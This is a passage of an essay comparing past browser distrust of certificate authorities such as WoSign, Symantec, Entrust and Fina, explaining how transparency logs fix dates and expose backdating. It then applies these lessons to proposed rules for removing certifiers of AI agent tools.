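In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) supported an arrangement in which Entrust would check applicants for another certificate authority (CA), SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any mistakes. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) wrote on Entrust's behalf that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision. Sectigo, another CA, had acquired Entrust's certificate business by the end of January 2025, according to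 the thread *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025).

Neither browser maker had to show that an attacker had used a faulty certificate. Hurst's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (Unmitigated Risk, 2025) lists three habits that get CAs removed: giving shallow explanations for mistakes, repeating them and breaking promises to improve. This is a sensible test because a browser maker can't watch a CA at work, so the way the CA handles a small mistake is some of the best evidence of how it would handle a serious one.

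### Four cases compared

| CA | Main cause | Scale | Time to cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | False dates and a concealed takeover | 62 certificates with suspect dates | 65 days after GitHub complained to Google |
| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Partners issued certificates without proper oversight | At least 30,000 certificates; over 30% of the market in 2015 | 10 months for new certificates, 21 months for all |
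| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated errors and broken promises | 395 and 322 faulty certificates in two earlier incidents | About four years after the 2020 incidents |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated compliance failures | Both among the CAs that share under 0.7% of the market | Two months after the announcement |

The times have different starting points because there isn't always a clear first complaint. WoSign, a Chinese CA, looks like the fastest case if measured from 17 August 2016, when GitHub told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). But Google had already contacted WoSign about other faults in April 2015.

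The GitHub certificate came from a serious flaw. Once applicants had proved they controlled one domain, they could add any other domain to the order. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* records that WoSign noticed the certificate the next day and revoked it, but didn't look for others. WoSign fixed the flaw two months later, in an unrelated update.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) refers to "patterns of concerning behavior" over the past year by the two CAs removed in 2025, but doesn't list the incidents. Chunghwa Telecom, which is 35.29% owned by a Taiwanese ministry, blamed its failure to adjust its procedures to Chrome's new rules in time and said no keys had leaked. Outsiders can look up the incident reports, but Google's decision would have been easier to check if it had named the ones it relied on, as Mozilla did with Entrust.

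Some roots are removed for reasons other than misconduct. Chrome is phasing out roots that are used for more than websites. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new certificates from three DigiCert roots for this reason, although existing certificates remain valid until they expire (DigiCert, *Google Chrome Root Removal*, 2026). On 10 July Google told a Spanish CA that one of its roots broke the same rule (clopez, 2026, in *Firmaprofesional*). Google's policy normally sets a cut-off 90 days after Google detects such a breach. Mozilla also listed several roots for removal in April 2026, some without a replacement (Wilson, in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*).

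### Why a cut-off needs an independent clock

Chrome still accepts unexpired certificates from the certificate authorities Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock if a transparency log recorded them by the end of 31 July 2025. Existing customers therefore don't have to replace their certificates immediately. The cutoff works only if a certificate authority can't backdate new certificates.

The CA chooses the start date on each certificate it issues. WoSign exploited this when the industry banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking start dates. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes 62 SHA-1 certificates from WoSign that were all dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday. WoSign's staff seem to have issued other certificates of this type by hand, since the times on those almost always fell within working hours, with a gap for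 lunch. The times on the 62 were spread over the full 24 hours.

Six of the 62 also contained transparency-log timestamps 10 to 28 days later than their start dates. One had a start date of 20 December and a log timestamp of 18 January. WoSign must have signed it on or after 18 January, because the signed data included the timestamp.

WoSign blamed delays and a software bug for the six and said that most of the others were genuine. Only three of the six had log timestamps after the ban began, so evasion is cryptographically proven only for those three. The evidence for the rest is circumstantial but strong. Among WoSign's other certificates with log timestamps, none had a gap of more than 51 hours.

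Mozilla based WoSign's cut-off on certificates' start dates, even though WoSign had already backdated certificates. In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla threatened immediate and permanent removal if anyone found more backdating. Ayer (2024) argues in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that such threats are nearly meaningless. Firefox didn't require certificates to be logged at the time, so a certificate authority could backdate a certificate and keep it out of the logs.

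Ayer would limit the expiry date instead. Entrust's last permitted certificates could run for 398 days after 30 November 2024, so Firefox could reject any that expired after 2 January 2026. The CA could still issue new certificates in the meantime, but backdating them wouldn't gain it any extra time. This is a good fallback for software that can't check a log.

### How a transparency log works

A log provides a date that the CA can't choose:

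1. The CA prepares a draft of the certificate, called a precertificate. It contains the website's name and public key, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the draft to several logs, which other organisations usually run. Each log returns a signed receipt with the current time and a promise to publish the entry soon, usually within a day.
3. The CA puts the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
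4. The log adds the draft to its record. It hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes those, and continues until one hash represents the whole record. The log then signs that hash.
5. The browser verifies the receipts with the logs' public keys. If the CA is subject to a cut-off, Chrome compares the date with the earliest receipt.
6. Website owners, or monitoring services that they use, search the log for certificates in their names.

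With this structure, anyone can check a log without downloading all of it. Proving that a log of *n* entries contains a particular one takes about log₂ *n* hashes, which for a billion entries is 30 hashes, or less than 1 kB with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's, so the operator can't delete an entry unnoticed. The operator could show different logs to different people, but they would discover this if they compared the signed hashes.

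A CA can't forge a receipt without the log's private key, and it can't reuse an old one because each receipt covers the exact contents of one draft. A CA could obtain a receipt on 31 July and finish the certificate in September, but the draft already fixes the website's name and key, so the CA would have to know before the deadline what it wanted to issue.

A dishonest log operator is a bigger risk. Chrome uses the earliest receipt, so one false date could get a certificate past the cut-off, although a later date on another log's receipt would be a warning sign. Mozilla's proposed terms for readmitting WoSign required receipts from at least one Google log and one non-Google log that WoSign and StartCom didn't control.

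The receipt is also only a promise to publish the certificate. On Unmitigated Risk, Hurst describes a planned redesign of web certificates in which each certificate would contain proof that it is already in the record.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Logs can't stop a CA from issuing a certificate to the wrong party, and they help only if somebody reads them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the locations of websites. The Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

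Cloudflare learned of the Fina certificates around the start of September 2025, about 18 months after Fina issued the first one. It heard about them from outsiders, including members of a mailing list about transparency logs. According to a public incident report, one of the certificates also named test11.hr and test12.hr, which fits Fina's explanation that it was testing its system. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

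The company had access to monitoring, but iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare's admission that the alerts were too noisy, that staff couldn't keep up with manual reviews and that it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains. Alerts limited to CAs that Cloudflare doesn't use would probably have been few enough for staff to read.

A log doesn't determine whether a certificate authority (CA) deserves trust. According to Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft trusted the CA Fina, while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates, so Microsoft's customers gained little from trusting it. But a mistake by a tiny CA can put as many people at risk as a mistake by a large one.

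### Is a large certifier too big to remove?

Symantec ran several of the oldest CAs, including VeriSign and Thawte. On 19 January 2017 someone posted to a Mozilla mailing list about a series of questionable certificates. Symantec first reported 127, but the number grew to at least 30,000 as Google asked more questions. At least four outside organisations had been able to issue certificates through Symantec's systems without proper supervision.

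Removing Symantec at once would have broken a large part of the web. According to Google's first proposal, in March 2017, Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox, though this figure gives extra weight to busy sites. Under the proposal, Chrome would have gradually reduced the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates to nine months. Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017) says the proposal looked likely to paralyse Symantec. Some developers complained that they couldn't work out when their sites would break.

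The browser makers and Symantec eventually settled on a handover to DigiCert, another CA. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* give the stages for Chrome:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert takes over; later certificates from Symantec's old system won't work |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects certificates from before June 2016, the ones most at risk |
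| October 2018 | Chrome 70 starts to reject all the rest, beginning with a small share of users |

Website owners did most of the work of replacing Symantec's certificates. A scan by Rapid7 (2017) found about 7.3 million valid certificates from three of Symantec's brands, nearly 525,000 of which would stop working at the first deadline. Owners who replaced an old certificate with another from Symantec's old system had to replace the new one too before October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which didn't charge for replacements, but owners still had to install them.

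Many website owners were slow to replace their Symantec certificates. In July 2018, 3.5% of the top million websites still had certificates that would soon stop working, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. In October the share was still well over 1%, or more than 10,000 sites, and Mozilla (2018) postponed the last stage of removing trust in Firefox.

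In the discussion of Google's proposal, a customer of StartCom, which WoSign had secretly bought, complained that innocent websites were being punished for their certificate authority's misconduct. The customer wrote that StartCom had charged less than a tenth of what its competitors did. Another participant replied that customers should blame the certificate authority. That is fair, but customers would still have to pay for new certificates, and few could have known about the takeover while WoSign was denying it.

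Browser makers were able to remove Symantec because it had a successor ready, they agreed on a plan, and they had plenty of time. Agreement mattered because, as Google had warned, visitors tend to blame the browser if only one browser rejects a CA. For 21 months, Chrome continued to accept at least some certificates from a system that Google no longer trusted. A large CA may be too big to remove more quickly in an emergency. If thieves had stolen Symantec's keys, as an intruder took control of DigiNotar's, the browser makers would have had to choose between breaking a large share of websites and leaving their visitors exposed.

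Let's Encrypt is bigger than Symantec was, with 46.52% of certificates, according to figures on Hurst's blog. If it had to stop, the other CAs together would need to issue 87% more certificates. Automation would help, because most of Let's Encrypt's customers already use software to renew and might only have to change a setting. From March 2027, Google will require every CA in Chrome to support automatic renewal. But nobody has tried to move nearly half of the web's certificates at once.

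### Who could remove an AI certifier

AI certifiers have no established equivalent of a root program. Agent makers are in the best position to run one, because their software can check an approval before it loads a tool. A marketplace could stop accepting a certifier's approvals for new listings, but it has less control over tools that users have already installed.

Many of these companies have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenClaw, for example, make agents, run marketplaces and review tools themselves. Such a company could remove a certifier that competes with its own reviews, or one that keeps approving a rival's tools. It might also be slow to punish mistakes by its own reviewers.

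The web has a similar conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft can remove certifiers from trust, but they also compete with them, with 8.88% and 3.45% of the certificate market. One participant in the 2017 discussion noticed that Google relied on Symantec for its own certificates. The final plan exempted a small number of independently run and audited CAs under Symantec's roots. The exemption may have been reasonable, but Google was in effect deciding a case in which it had an interest.

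Three things limit the abuse of this power on the web. Outsiders can read the incident reports and judge whether a removal was fair. Other root programs can disagree, as Safari and Edge did when they kept accepting Chunghwa Telecom's certificates after Chrome announced its cut-off. Companies can overrule Chrome on their own computers by adding a CA's root certificate.

These limits would be weaker for AI certifiers. A log timestamp can prove that WoSign backdated a certificate, but whether a skill is dangerous is often a matter of judgement. A certifier that approves tools for security testers might look careless to an agent maker that classes the same tools as malware. An agent maker that wanted to remove a competitor could easily find such a disagreement.

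### What a workable arrangement would need

Removing a certifier is less disruptive when tools have approval from more than one. Taiwan's government sites had been adding certificates from other CAs since March 2025, so they were better prepared for Chrome's decision than the Dutch notaries were for DigiNotar's removal. Suppose a certifier has approved 30% of the tools in a marketplace of 60,000. If it is removed and those tools have no other approval, somebody has to review 18,000 of them. At 38 minutes each, as in the earlier estimates, that would take one person about 71 months.

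If an agent accepts approval from either of two certifiers, a dishonest publisher needs to fool only the weaker one. If the agent requires both approvals, removing one certifier stops every tool that certifier approved. A compromise is to require both for installation, but let an installed tool run with one approval for 90 days after a certifier is removed, while the publisher finds another. This would double the cost of review, so it makes most sense for tools that can send money or read private files.

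The outside log that helps a certifier recover from a break-in would also give each approval a reliable date, so an agent maker could reject approvals issued after a cut-off date and keep the earlier ones. Approvals would also need expiry dates. Entrust's old certificates expired within 398 days, but an old approval without an expiry date would last as long as the tool.

Rejecting only the certificates issued after a certain date works when the certifier has become unreliable but its earlier work is mostly sound. If it never examined the tools properly, its older approvals are no better than its new ones. Chrome rejected Symantec's oldest certificates first for a similar reason.

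Certifiers should also publicly report their mistakes, including which malicious tools they approved, how long each approval stood and what they changed afterwards. Agent makers shouldn't judge certifiers only by the number of mistakes they report, because a certifier that looked for its own mistakes would then seem worse than one that didn't.

The rules for removing a certifier should be published, and should give the grounds for removal, the evidence required, the notice period and how the certifier can reply. Some grounds can be measured, such as the share of secretly planted malicious tools that a certifier approves. The agent maker's own reviewers should have to pass the same test, and someone other than the agent maker should publish the results.

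An agent maker that also certifies tools shouldn't be able to remove a competitor permanently on its own. In an emergency, it could suspend new approvals for two weeks, but it would then need an independent panel's agreement to go further. The rules should also cover the sale of certifiers. Google tells certificate authorities (CAs) not to assume that trust is transferable, and it requires 30 days' notice of a change of ownership where the law allows. Without such a rule, a removed certifier could return by buying a trusted one, much as WoSign's customers could have moved to StartCom, which WoSign also controlled.

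**A tested way to move tools to another certifier.** Since version 128, Chrome has had a setting that simulates removing a certificate authority (CA), so website owners can see what would break. Google also retires roots once their keys are 15 years old, which gives CAs regular practice in moving customers to new roots. An agent could have a similar test mode that lists every tool that would stop working without a particular certifier.

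The test has to include smaller agents that copy a larger agent's list of certifiers. Ayer found that many programs copy Mozilla's list of CAs in a format that can't include a cut-off date. Most of them would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject all Entrust certificates, including the old ones. If this happened with AI certifiers, one agent would keep installing tools that a removed certifier had just approved, while another would disable tools that were supposed to keep working.
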